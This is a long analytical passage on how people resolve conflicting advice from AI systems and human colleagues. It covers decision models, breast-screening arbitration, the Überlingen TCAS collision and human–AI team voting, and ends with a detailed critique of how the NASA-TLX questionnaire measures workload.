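In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues fitted a related model to decisions about air traffic. Their 24 participants each made 2,400 judgements about whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other, half of them unaided and half with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Correct advice raised accuracy from 89% to 94%. When the advice was wrong, accuracy dropped to 73% and responses were slower.

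In this model, each possible answer has its own running total, and the person gives the answer whose total reaches its limit first. Advice could add to the total for the answer it recommends (*excitation*) or slow the total for the other answer (*inhibition*). The data mainly supported inhibition. This explains the delay, because wrong advice slows the total for the right answer even when the person sees that the advice is wrong. Inhibition also offers some protection against wrong advice, since it can't produce an answer until the person has taken in evidence from the aircraft. The researchers had encouraged this caution by penalizing people much more for accepting wrong advice than for rejecting right advice.

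*Automated decision aids* (2023) compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time in a similar task. It found that people mostly used the less reliable aid as an adviser, but let the more reliable one contribute directly to their answer. Correct responses given against wrong advice were again slower than comparable unaided ones. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) summarise the pattern in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*: people rely largely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and start to use excitation when it is more reliable.

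These experiments had one adviser, but the model can also be applied to two who disagree. Suppose an answer needs 10 units of evidence, and the case itself supplies 4 units a second for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. Ignoring noise, the operator decides in 2.5 seconds. If each adviser reduces the evidence for the answer it opposes by 1 unit a second, the rates fall to 3 and 1, and the decision takes 3.3 seconds. If each instead adds 1 unit a second for the answer it recommends, the rates rise to 5 and 3, and the decision takes 2 seconds. Conflict between two highly trusted advisers could therefore speed up a decision, and with noise, the operator would choose the wrong answer more often. The formula alone isn't enough to predict this effect, because an operator who notices the conflict may also become more cautious, but it is a reason not to assume that conflict always causes delay.

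The evidence on caution is mixed. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) showed members of the public X-rays with a one-line verdict, such as "fractured", and asked whether they agreed. In the first experiment, with 46 people, responses took 125 milliseconds longer when the verdict contradicted the image. A second experiment of the same size found no such effect. In both, people responded more slowly when they believed the verdict came from an AI rather than humans, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. The researchers attribute this to greater caution towards AI, but the first experiment supported that explanation much more strongly. Prompts to hurry appeared at unpredictable moments, which may have limited any delay.

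Doubt about even a single adviser can slow a decision. In the study by Tatasciore and colleagues, 67 of the students used an aid that labelled each recommendation as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which meant that it was right 90% or 60% of the time. When the label was "somewhat" confident, people took longer and rated their workload higher, at 4.5 compared with 4.2 on a ten-point scale completed after each mission. They rejected more wrong advice (74% compared with 64%) but accepted less right advice (87% compared with 91%), and their ability to tell right advice from wrong did not change significantly. Second opinions on film reviews had a similar effect, making people slower and more sceptical without making them better judges. The study also shows that a rating taken straight after a decision can detect the extra effort, at least when the cause is doubt.

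### Reading times in radiology

Differences in time are much larger in clinical records. In a German breast-screening programme, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* recorded a median reading time of 16 seconds for examinations the AI had marked as normal and 30 seconds for those it had left unclassified. The median was 99 seconds for "safety net" examinations, in which the AI prompts the radiologist to look again at something suspicious after she has judged the examination normal.

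A serious contradiction could plausibly add a minute or more, but the comparison can't show how much of the extra time the contradiction caused. Images that the AI flags as suspicious are likely to be harder to read, and a safety-net case includes a second look by design.

Professionals can also resolve conflicts very quickly. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, a randomised trial, collected 26,505 reviews of disagreements between an AI and the radiologist or radiographer reading the X-ray. Disagreements affected about 30% of the X-rays. The readers said they could dismiss most of the AI's false alarms rapidly, though their impressions are weaker evidence than recorded times. The researchers expect the extra work to depend on how familiar users are with the AI's strengths and weaknesses. Quick dismissals may also miss some cancers. Some patients whose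 positive AI finding a reader had dismissed were later diagnosed with cancer, although the researchers know of only a few definite errors by readers.

An average over all cases can hide the extra time spent when reader and AI disagree. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, six radiologists looked for lesions on liver scans. With AI, their median reading time for finding all lesions fell from 38 to 30 seconds, while in a task limited to suspected cancer spread it changed by only a second. Suppose AI saves ten seconds on the 90% of scans where reader and AI agree and adds 30 seconds on the rest. The average still falls by six seconds, so a hospital that tracked only the average would miss the delay on the scans where the AI's advice was most doubtful.

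### Deciding under time pressure

Emergency teams sometimes don't have time for even a short delay. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other trauma-care providers, who had limited time to decide whether injured patients in 12 simulated cases needed a life-saving intervention. They made more correct decisions when a simulated AI summarised the patient's information and gave a recommendation than without AI support, even though some recommendations were wrong. The support did not slow their decisions.

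The timing of the recommendation may explain why. It appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already reached an initial decision and could use it as a quick check. This timing is harder to arrange in a real emergency, because information about the patient keeps changing. An early recommendation rests on incomplete information, while a later one may arrive after the team has acted. The experiment used one AI adviser and averaged its results across right and wrong recommendations, so it does not show how long people take to resolve a contradiction.

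*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* also reviews three earlier experiments on time pressure, none of which used experts. In the first, people saw an AI's prediction before answering, and those with less time were less likely to adjust it enough when it was wrong. In the second, people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with less time were less likely to accept it. People in a hurry apparently keep the first answer they have, whether it came from the AI or from themselves. In the third, people under time pressure responded faster, and with similar accuracy, when they saw the recommendation before making their own decision rather than after.

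The accumulation model suggests how this can happen. A deadline forces the operator to decide on less evidence, which the model represents by moving the limits closer to the starting point. If she has no preference between two conflicting advisers, her choice becomes closer to a guess. If she slightly favours one, the running total starts nearer to that adviser's answer, and this small shift matters more when the limits are close. Van Maanen and colleagues found that people needed less evidence to agree with advice than to disagree with it, which is a shift of this kind.

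The next table uses the same weak evidence as before (a drift of 0.25) and gives the favoured adviser a head start of 0.25.

| Limit *a* | No favourite: chooses the wrong adviser | Follows the favourite when it is right | Follows the favourite when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (unhurried) | 32% | 75% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 38% | 74% | 51% |
| 0.5 (hurried) | 44% | 79% | 70% |

An operator who isn't rushed follows the adviser she prefers nearly twice as often when it is right as when it is wrong. Under time pressure, her preference is no stronger, but she follows that adviser most of the time whether it is right or wrong, so her decision depends mainly on which adviser she favoured at the start.

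If an operator knows which adviser is more accurate but has no time to check the advice, deferring to that adviser is better than guessing. However, she may favour an adviser for a worse reason, such as its position on the screen or the fact that it answered first.

Conflict can also create time pressure. Suppose a case takes 10 seconds when the advisers agree and 45 when they conflict. The average is about 13 seconds if they conflict on 9.5% of cases and about 21 if they conflict on 32%. An operator who receives a new case every 20 seconds can keep up at the lower rate, but at the higher rate she falls steadily behind unless she stops checking some of the conflicts. Skipping those checks would lower her average time, and a supervisor who saw only the times might think she had become better at resolving conflicts.

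## When a human colleague and a machine disagree

On the night of 1 July 2002, the crew of a Russian airliner received opposite instructions from an air traffic controller and an automated collision-avoidance system. They had about half a minute to act and followed the controller. Their Tupolev collided with a Boeing cargo jet near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

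### The Überlingen collision

The aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses. Both carried a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of ground controllers. TCAS first warns the crew of nearby traffic. If the risk of collision remains, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so if one crew is instructed to climb, the other is instructed to descend.

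In the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute from cockpit recordings, flight data, radio traffic and radar.

| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
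| 21:34:59 | 33 | A copilot on the Tupolev points out the instruction to climb, and the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing crew report their descent by radio, but the controller does not hear them |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide |

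The controller knew where both aircraft were, but not that TCAS had issued instructions. He was working alone while a colleague rested, an arrangement his managers had tolerated for years. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus on a separate radio frequency. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus.

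The Tupolev crew knew that their two instructions conflicted, but they made their decision without considering that the Boeing crew had very likely received a matching instruction to descend. The controller also mistakenly told them that the Boeing was ahead to their right, when it was to their left, so the captain probably searched the wrong part of the sky.

The BFU considered it possible that the captain trusted the controller more than TCAS, since he may have had high expectations of the controller and reservations about TCAS, but it could not establish his reasons. The order of the instructions may have mattered as much. The controller spoke seven seconds before TCAS issued its instruction, and the investigators believe the crew would have followed TCAS if he had not. The controller also had the advantage of authority, because crews must normally obey controllers. The Tupolev's operating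 manual prohibited manoeuvres against a resolution advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions.

The flight data may show a moment of hesitation. Six seconds after the TCAS instruction to climb, the pilot flying the Tupolev pulled back on the control column, and the descent stopped getting steeper. Three seconds later, as the controller was repeating his instruction to descend, the pilot pushed the column forward again. If this was hesitation, the crew considered the conflict for about nine seconds and did not reconsider it, even when TCAS issued its stronger advisory and the copilot repeated the instruction to climb.

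### Which instruction takes priority

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever the controller says. The current UK rule, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires this unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory, and must tell the controller about it as soon as their workload permits. The controller must then not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew report being clear of the conflict.

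According to FlightGlobal, one reason to put TCAS first is that its information is more accurate and updates faster than the controller's radar. Another is that TCAS gives the two aircraft coordinated instructions. The controller's instruction to descend might have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, but it became dangerous when the Boeing crew followed TCAS. A rule that each crew can expect the other to follow is therefore safer than letting each crew judge which adviser seems more reliable.

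The ACAS II Bulletin explains that the controller's clearances always take precedence unless TCAS has issued a resolution advisory, and that pilots must not use the traffic display to plan their own manoeuvres. Even when TCAS has priority, crews may not follow it. In 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. According to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, one crew followed TCAS at first but then switched to the controller's instructions.

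### Choosing a convoy route

The two best-known experiments on this kind of conflict only partly vary who gives which advice. In one of them, *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation* (Lyons and Stokes, 2011), 40 people chose routes for a military convoy using explicit advice from a human and information from an automated map. The danger of attack was low, moderate or high. Participants followed the human less often when the danger was high, which suggests that they relied more on the map. Yet they reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on each source.

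Lyons and Stokes varied the danger by changing how vulnerable the routes were to attack. This may have changed the evidence as well as the stakes, since a map showing a serious threat on the human's preferred route is a good reason to reject it. The result therefore doesn't show that people generally turn to machines when the stakes rise.

*Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (Pearson, Welk and colleagues, 2016) reports an online experiment with 126 students that adapted the task, and cites Überlingen as a reason for studying such conflicts. The map showed three routes, the locations of past bombs and enemy territory, which implied that the route with the least danger was best. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a different route, and neither source recommended the third. Each student made one choice, then rated their trust in the map and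 the officer, their workload and the risk they perceived.

Students who reported higher workload trusted the map less (β = −0.23), and students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more (β = 0.20). A β of −0.23 means that trust tended to be 0.23 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in workload. Workload accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust in the map, and perceived risk for about 4% in trust in the officer, as estimated by squaring the coefficients. A student's general tendency to trust mattered more in both cases.

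More students chose the officer's route than the map's, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that people had no preference, because even a 73 to 53 split would not have been significant if all 126 students had chosen one of the two recommended routes.

Pearson and colleagues' main result is that trust in automation decreased as workload increased. They did not vary workload, so this doesn't show that heavier workload lowered trust. They suggest that people under heavy load have too little capacity left to assess whether a tool is trustworthy. The reverse is equally plausible, because a student who distrusted the map might have worked harder to compare it with the officer's advice. A confusing map could also have caused both the effort and the distrust. The students rated their workload after the decision and after the trust questions, so the timing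 doesn't help separate these explanations. The workload scale also had low internal consistency.

The experiment also can't show whether conflict increases workload. Every student faced exactly one conflict, so there was no agreement control.

The study by Pearson and colleagues also doesn't cleanly compare humans with machines, because the officer stated a recommendation aloud, while students had to work out the map's preference from its symbols. Pearson and colleagues acknowledge that the map was not true automation. A fairer test would compare identical written recommendations from an AI and an officer. The researchers randomly varied whether students received the map first, the officer's recommendation first, or both together. This could have shown whether order matters, as it may have at Überlingen, but they report no results for those groups.

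The experiments' findings on risk can both be true, although they appear to contradict each other. Lyons and Stokes compared choices across scenarios and found that people relied less on the human when the danger increased. Pearson and colleagues compared the attitudes of students who saw the same scenario and found that those who felt more at risk trusted the human more. A person may express confidence in a colleague and still take the other route.

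### Outvoted by AI teammates

The convoy participants could reject either source. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a person and two AI teammates equal votes on the design of a bridge, so the AI teammates could outvote the person if they agreed with each other. According to Psychology Today's *When AI Overrules You* (2025), 175 engineering students worked through 30 trials. In each, all three team members proposed a change to the bridge and then voted on the proposals. The team adopted the majority's choice and saw whether it had helped.

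Students who were outvoted showed no strong negative emotions when the team's choice turned out better than their own would have. However, changes in their self-confidence did not consistently match whether the team's choice had been better or worse than theirs. A person who draws the wrong lesson from being overruled may defend poor ideas or abandon good ones in later votes.

A single AI teammate that was often wrong significantly damaged the team's performance. Suppose one person and two AI teammates decide by majority vote, and each vote is either right or wrong. If the person is right 70% of the time, each AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 86% of the time. If one of the AIs is right only 40% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 71%, below the 80% that the better AI would achieve alone. An operator with the final say could learn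 to ignore the weak AI, but under majority voting its vote still counts as much as the others.

When a person votes with two AI teammates, the person's vote affects the outcome only when the AIs disagree, so disagreement gives the person more reason to put effort into the decision. In the calculation, the AIs disagree in 32% of cases when both are good and in 56% when one is good and the other poor.

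### A faulty tool or a difficult teammate

How people react to being overruled may depend on how they think about the AI. In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from research on human teams between *task conflict*, which is disagreement about how best to do the work, and *relationship conflict*, which comes from personal animosity. They propose that people who see an AI as an advanced tool will treat a disagreement as a technical problem, while people who see it as humanlike may feel that it is unsupportive or is taking over their role.

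For technical disagreements, Matthews and colleagues use the *Brunswik lens model*, which represents a judgement as a weighted combination of imperfect clues. A dispatcher might give most weight to distance when she chooses a route, while a routing system gives most weight to recent traffic speeds. She can resolve the disagreement by checking which clue has better predicted arrival times. This won't help if she objects to the system choosing routes at all.

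Matthews and colleagues note that operators commonly ignore the machine in a conflict and rely on their own judgement. This saves effort, but it wastes good advice and prevents operators from learning when the machine is right. If the machine has the authority to decide, operators may be unable to ignore it, and Matthews and colleagues expect that a technical disagreement may then become personal. The calm reactions in the bridge experiment suggest that this need not happen, at least when people can see that the machine's choice worked.

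The theory is explicitly preliminary and mainly concerns conflict between an AI and the person using it. It could be extended to an operator who hears from both a colleague and an AI. The operator might favour the colleague for reasons unrelated to accuracy, since rejecting a colleague's advice may cause offence, which is usually not a concern with an AI. An experiment could test this by randomly attributing identical advice to a human or an AI.

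### Overruling the first reader in breast screening

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* comes close to such a test. Second readers agreed with the first reader on 93% of readings when the first reader was another radiologist and on 80% when it was an AI. Across both kinds of first reader, they corrected 213 of the first readers' 446 wrong readings and changed 68 of the 1,314 right ones to wrong.

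When the researchers compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI. They take this to mean that the radiologists scrutinised the AI's readings more closely. But the AI made different mistakes, many of them false alarms about harmless calcium deposits. The radiologists corrected 63% of its false alarms about large deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses. They may therefore have seemed more sceptical of the AI partly because some of its errors were easy to spot.

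The effect of the label is easier to interpret because the researchers assigned the label at random. Knowing who had read first raised the rate at which the radiologists corrected errors from 13.6% to 19.1%. However, the AI produced more false alarms than the human first readers, and final accuracy was lower after an AI reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%).

### What arbitration does to a disagreement

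In routine double reading, disagreements go to arbitration. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI replaces the second reader. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, and 22 professionals working in pairs arbitrated the cases that needed it. The final decisions were about as accurate as those made with two human readers.

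Arbitration removed most of the AI's false alarms, but also many of its early warnings. Of the cancers that the screening programme detected only at the next round, three years later, the AI or the first human reader had flagged 34.0% before arbitration, and 8.1% were still flagged after it. With two human readers, the figures were 12.8% before arbitration and 5.5% after.

The arbitrators' scepticism was understandable. Based on the published rates, the women they cleared after at least one reader had flagged them included about 3,900 without cancer and 117 who had cancer or developed it within the follow-up period, so clearing a woman was the right decision about 97% of the time. The arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI warnings. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of these cases, and in 36 of the 84 the AI had not marked it correctly. An arbitrator who checked the marked area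 in those 36 cases would have found little reason to believe the warning.

This experiment used old images, so no patient's care depended on it. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 105,934 women that compared AI-supported screening with standard double reading in practice. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, versus 1.76 with double reading). AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers and double reading detected 73.8%, with the same false-alarm rate. The trial compared whole screening procedures, so it can't show how well anyone resolved disagreements.

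### Fewer readings, more disputes

Screening studies often report large reductions in "workload", measured as the number of readings or the time they take. These figures measure task load but not how much effort the remaining work requires of readers.

Warren and colleagues found that replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of human readings, or cut it by 46% once they included the cases the AI could not process. But arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. The first centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the second also arbitrated cases that both readers wanted to recall, so it already had nearly three times as many arbitrations.

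| First centre | Two human readers | Human and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings | 46,038 | 23,019 |
| Arbitrations | 891 | 2,158 |
| Readings per arbitration | 52 | 11 |
| Share of reading time spent on arbitration | 9% | 32% |

The last row uses Warren and colleagues' assumption that one arbitration takes as much time as five ordinary readings. They estimate that the AI would save 40% of reading time across both centres, but applying the assumption to their published counts gives about 34%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a saving of 32.1% under the same assumption, with 46.4% fewer readings and 60.3% more arbitrations. At the first centre, the extra arbitrations would cancel out the saving only if an arbitration took as long as 18 readings.

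The effect on how hard the work feels is much less certain. An AI second reader takes over one reading of each mammogram, and most mammograms are normal, but people have to settle the disputes it adds. A reader's day could become shorter but harder. It could also become less monotonous, which might help vigilance. Counts of readings can't distinguish these possibilities, and an average across all staff can hide who does the extra work. At some centres, radiographers can read mammograms but not arbitrate, so they would do fewer readings while the radiologists who arbitrate would settle more disputes.

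*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes an upcoming UK trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites that will test whether software can replace the second reader. If the researchers record only the number of readings and the minutes spent, the results could show a reduced workload even if arbitrators have more than twice as many disputes to settle.

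## How NASA-TLX measures workload and what it misses

Researchers usually measure how hard such work feels by asking the people who do it, most often with the NASA-TLX questionnaire. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland treat workload as the burden of reaching a particular level of performance, so conflicting advice could raise it even if people's decisions were as good as before. The questionnaire may still miss the increase because people usually rate a whole session at once and the total score combines six scales.

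### Six ratings and two scores

After a task, the person marks six scales, and researchers convert the marks to numbers from 0 to 100. In the weighting step, the person also compares all 15 possible pairs of scales and chooses the scale in each pair that contributed more to the workload of that task. A scale's weight is the number of times the person chose it. Each scale appears in five pairs, so its weight lies between 0 and 5, and the six weights add up to 15.

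The table shows invented answers from an operator who has spent a session choosing between two advisers' recommendations.

| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt | 60 | 3 | 180 |
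| Performance | How successful they think they were (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work to perform as they did | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | How insecure, irritated, stressed or annoyed they felt | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| Total | | 310 | 15 | 995 |

*Raw TLX* is the plain average of the six ratings, and the weighted score divides the last column by the sum of the weights:

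Raw TLX = 310 / 6 = 51.7

weighted score = 995 / 15 = 66.3

The same answers give raw and weighted scores almost 15 points apart. Most of the gap comes from the physical demand scale, which lowers the raw score but has no weight in the weighted one. Without that scale, the raw average would be 61.0. Raw TLX therefore limits how high desk work can score. Someone who rates physical demand at 5 and everything else at 100 scores only 84.

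The performance scale runs from good to poor because, as Hart and Staveland explain, better performance usually goes with lower workload. The operator's 40 means she thinks she did fairly well. People can easily assume that a high number means success, a mistake Hart and Staveland warn about when people give their ratings aloud. If the operator made it, she would answer 60 instead of 40, and her Raw TLX would rise to 55.0 with no change in her workload.

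### How a few conflicts fade into the total

Suppose the operator handles 20 cases and her advisers conflict on four of them. Each conflict raises mental demand for that case by 20 points, and nothing else changes. If her rating at the end reflects the average case, mental demand rises by 4 points (4 cases × 20 points / 20 cases). Raw TLX averages mental demand with five other scales, so it rises by 0.67 points (4 / 6), one-thirtieth of the increase in each conflict case.

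The standard form divides each scale into steps of five points, so she may not be able to record a 4-point rise. In *Tipping the Scales*, Taylor lists inconsistent rounding and the lack of a standard scale design among the criticisms of NASA-TLX. In a large group, some people would move up a step, so the average could still show the change. But if one person misreads the performance scale as in the example above, her score changes by 3.3 points, five times as much as it changes because of the four conflicts.

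Weighting can make the effect larger or smaller. If mental demand has a weight of 5, a 4-point rise in it adds 1.33 points to the weighted score, twice as much as it adds to the raw score. If the conflicts mainly caused frustration, which has a weight of 1, a 4-point rise in frustration would add only 0.27. An operator who chooses weights for a whole session has little reason to give frustration a higher weight, because 16 of the 20 cases did not frustrate her.

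### Averages, peaks and endings

The calculation assumes that people average over cases when they look back. Some early laboratory results support this assumption. People's ratings of a block of mixed trials matched the block's average, with no extra weight for the first or last trials. But people might average over time, or mainly remember the hardest moment and the most recent one. The next table assumes a mental demand of 50 for an ordinary case and 70 for a conflict.

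| How the person arrives at the final rating | Rise in mental demand | Rise in Raw TLX |
|---|---|---|
| Average over cases | 4 | 0.7 |
| Average over time | 10.6 | 1.8 |
| Midpoint of the hardest and last cases, last case ordinary | 10 | 1.7 |
| Midpoint of the hardest and last cases, last case a conflict | 20 | 3.3 |

The second row uses the dispatcher's times, 45 seconds for a conflict and 10 for an agreement. Four conflicts take up 180 of the session's 340 seconds, so they get more than half the weight in an average over time.

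Evidence from air traffic control suggests that a task's hardest moment affects workload ratings more clearly than its ending does. In *The peak-end effects in controllers' mental workload evaluation*, 20 professional controllers completed four simulated tasks with different peak and final demands. A harder peak significantly raised their NASA-TLX ratings, while the effect of a harder ending was only marginally significant. *Exploring the Peak-End Effects in Air Traffic Controllers' Mental Workload Ratings* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found both effects in controllers' ratings, though the controllers were aware only of the effect of the peak. The pattern also extends beyond experts. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, 401 people rated their effort during and after a memory task, and their peak and final ratings during the task predicted the rating they gave afterwards.

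If people rate a session with conflicting advice in the same way, the effect of conflict fades less than the 0.67 points suggest. But the rating would not depend on how often the advisers conflicted, since one conflict can set the peak as well as four. And if the dispatcher also handled a motorway pile-up with a mental demand of 90, that call would set the peak, and the conflicts would not affect her rating unless one came at the end of her shift.

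Workload ratings given after a task depend on memory. Hart and Staveland point out that each moment's experience replaces the last, and that people can later judge only what they remember. The timing of a rating therefore affects the result. In two of the four experiments in *Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement*, a single rating after a series of tasks was higher than the average of ratings given straight after each task. In a third, this was true for complex tasks but not for simple ones. This makes studies that collect one rating at the end hard to compare with studies that collect one after every case, even if both use the same questions. Ratings taken during the task rely less on memory but interrupt the work.

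### Whether six ratings add up to anything

Researchers who average the six ratings have to treat a 10-point step as the same amount everywhere on a scale, and on every scale. Hart and Staveland acknowledged that their numbers might not have this property. In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) treat the ratings' level of measurement as a fundamental problem for the score.

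Which of two displays has the higher average workload can depend on how points on one NASA-TLX scale compare with points on another. Suppose an operator rates one display of two advisers' recommendations 40 for mental demand and 60 for frustration, and rates another 60 and 45. The averages are 50 and 52.5, so the second display looks more demanding. But if going from 45 to 60 in frustration feels like a 30-point increase in mental demand, the first display's frustration should count as 75. Its average would then be 57.5, which reverses the order, and the ratings don't show which order is right.

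In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, a 2025 paper on human-computer interaction (HCI), Babaei, Dingler and colleagues cite evidence that workload ratings follow an S-shaped curve, so equal steps on the scale do not represent equal changes in workload. Researchers can avoid adding scales that measure different things by comparing one scale at a time, as Narayanan and Feigh did when they found lower mental demand and effort among people with a team model. Researchers who do this have to correct for testing six scales, unless they choose one in advance.

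It is also unclear what the total measures. Babaei and colleagues examined 75 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction and found 22 terms for what NASA-TLX was supposed to capture, including difficulty, effort and cognitive load. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* defends concepts such as workload on the grounds that they do not have to correspond to something real, as long as they help to predict. On that view, a workload score should be judged by whether it predicts errors, delays or people's later choices.

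By that standard, the evidence for workload ratings is mixed. A rise in a person's rating on a single workload question predicted misses in only one of the two air traffic experiments by Griffiths and colleagues. When Babaei and colleagues had people type with an unfamiliar one-key keyboard, Raw TLX scores correlated only weakly with typing speed (−0.23).

Researchers also disagree about the weights. In the experiments they used to develop the questionnaire, Hart and Staveland found that weighting reduced irrelevant differences between people more than a plain average did. Babaei and colleagues cite a later analysis in which averaging alone explained the improvement, and they recommend the raw, unweighted score. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* (Said, Gozdzik and colleagues, 2020) cites research showing that the weighted and raw scores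 are highly correlated.

A high correlation means that raw and weighted scores tend to rank tasks in the same order, but it doesn't make their levels interchangeable. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) notes that the two scores can differ greatly in particular cases, as 51.7 and 66.3 do. Of the papers that Babaei and colleagues examined, only 14 explicitly reported using the raw score and two the weighted score. Readers comparing workload across studies often can't tell which score each study used.

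### An internal consistency of 0.49

In the convoy experiment, where students chose between a map's route and an officer's, Pearson and colleagues report an internal consistency of 0.49 for NASA-TLX. The figure is *Cronbach's alpha*, which measures how closely the answers to a set of questions go together. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. If the six scales vary equally and *r* is the average correlation between them, then

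alpha = 6*r* / (1 + 5*r*)

An alpha of 0.49 implies an average correlation between the scales of only about 0.14. Pearson and colleagues suspect that the physical scale lowered alpha, since students sitting at a computer may have interpreted a question about physical difficulty in different ways and mostly given low answers.

This probably explains only part of the low figure. Even if the physical ratings were uncorrelated with the others, the remaining five scales would have an average correlation of about 0.21 and an alpha of about 0.57, still well below 0.7. Students who misread the direction of the performance scale could have lowered the figure further.

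Study design also affects how strongly the ratings correlate. Hart and Staveland's validation study covered 13 tasks, and a hard task tends to raise several ratings at once. Their published correlations average about 0.5, which corresponds to an alpha of about 0.86. Pearson and colleagues gave everyone the same task, so their figure depends entirely on differences in how people reacted to it.

Other studies report higher values with fewer scales. *Is Positive Affect as a Trait Related to Higher Heart Rate Variability* left out the physical scale and reports values from 0.80 to 0.90. *Developing a rehabilitation intervention difficulty index* left out both the physical and performance scales and reports 0.80. But a Persian version with all six scales reached 0.85, so including the physical scale does not always lead to a low value. *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*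 (Mansikka and Virtanen, 2026) examines whether researchers can drop less relevant scales without making the measure less valid.

A low alpha is a defect only if the six ratings are meant to measure the same thing. *Subjective Workload and Cognitive Failure Among Emergency Nurses*, which used the Persian version, instead treats them as distinct components that together form workload. Such components need not rise together, since a task can be frustrating without being rushed. Hart seems to have leaned towards the view that the ratings measure one thing. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic TLX*, quote her as saying that the scales are "all measuring some aspect of the same underlying entity".

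The reason for the low alpha affects how to read the main finding by Pearson and colleagues, that students who reported more workload trusted the map less. If the low alpha reflects random error, the true relationship is probably stronger than the published −0.23, because random error weakens correlations. A standard correction would put it at about −0.35. If the scales measure distinct sources of load, the total score can't show which one was related to trust. A student frustrated by the map's symbols had an obvious reason to distrust it, while one who merely felt rushed did not. Analysing the six ratings separately could have distinguished these cases.

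### Personal anchors

People given the same task give very different NASA-TLX ratings, although they largely agree about which of several tasks is harder. Hart and Staveland doubt that people have stored examples of low, medium and high workload, so people probably compare a task with whatever similar experience comes to mind. Hart and Staveland recommend giving participants a shared reference task, or at least examples of how easy and hard the tasks will be. Within-subjects designs also reduce the problem.

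The typing experiment by Babaei and colleagues shows what can happen without a common reference. Groups of letters lit up in turn, and 98 participants pressed the space bar when the right group was lit. Each group stayed lit for one second in the slow version and half a second in the fast one. People needed about twice as many steps per letter in the fast version (11.8 versus 5.6), yet they rated its workload slightly lower (48 versus 52). The difference in ratings was not statistically significant, and Babaei and colleagues conclude that NASA-TLX may not be sensitive enough.

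But each participant saw only one speed, so nobody could compare the two. The fast version also may not have been much harder. The two groups typed at almost the same speed, perhaps because people with the fast version let letters go by and waited for the next round. Their 11.8 steps of half a second took 5.9 seconds, while the slow group's 5.6 steps of one second took 5.6 seconds. The result is a good reason to be wary of comparing ratings between groups, but it is weaker evidence that people can't report a difference in workload.

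### When ratings and performance part ways

Perceived workload and performance can rise or fall together. Wickens and Yeh (1988) explain why in *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*. In their theory, performance depends on how much mental resource a person invests, how efficiently they use it, and how much their tasks compete for the same resources. Perceived workload rises mainly with the amount invested and the demands on working memory (the information a person has to hold in mind). Investing more resources can therefore improve performance and also raise the workload rating.

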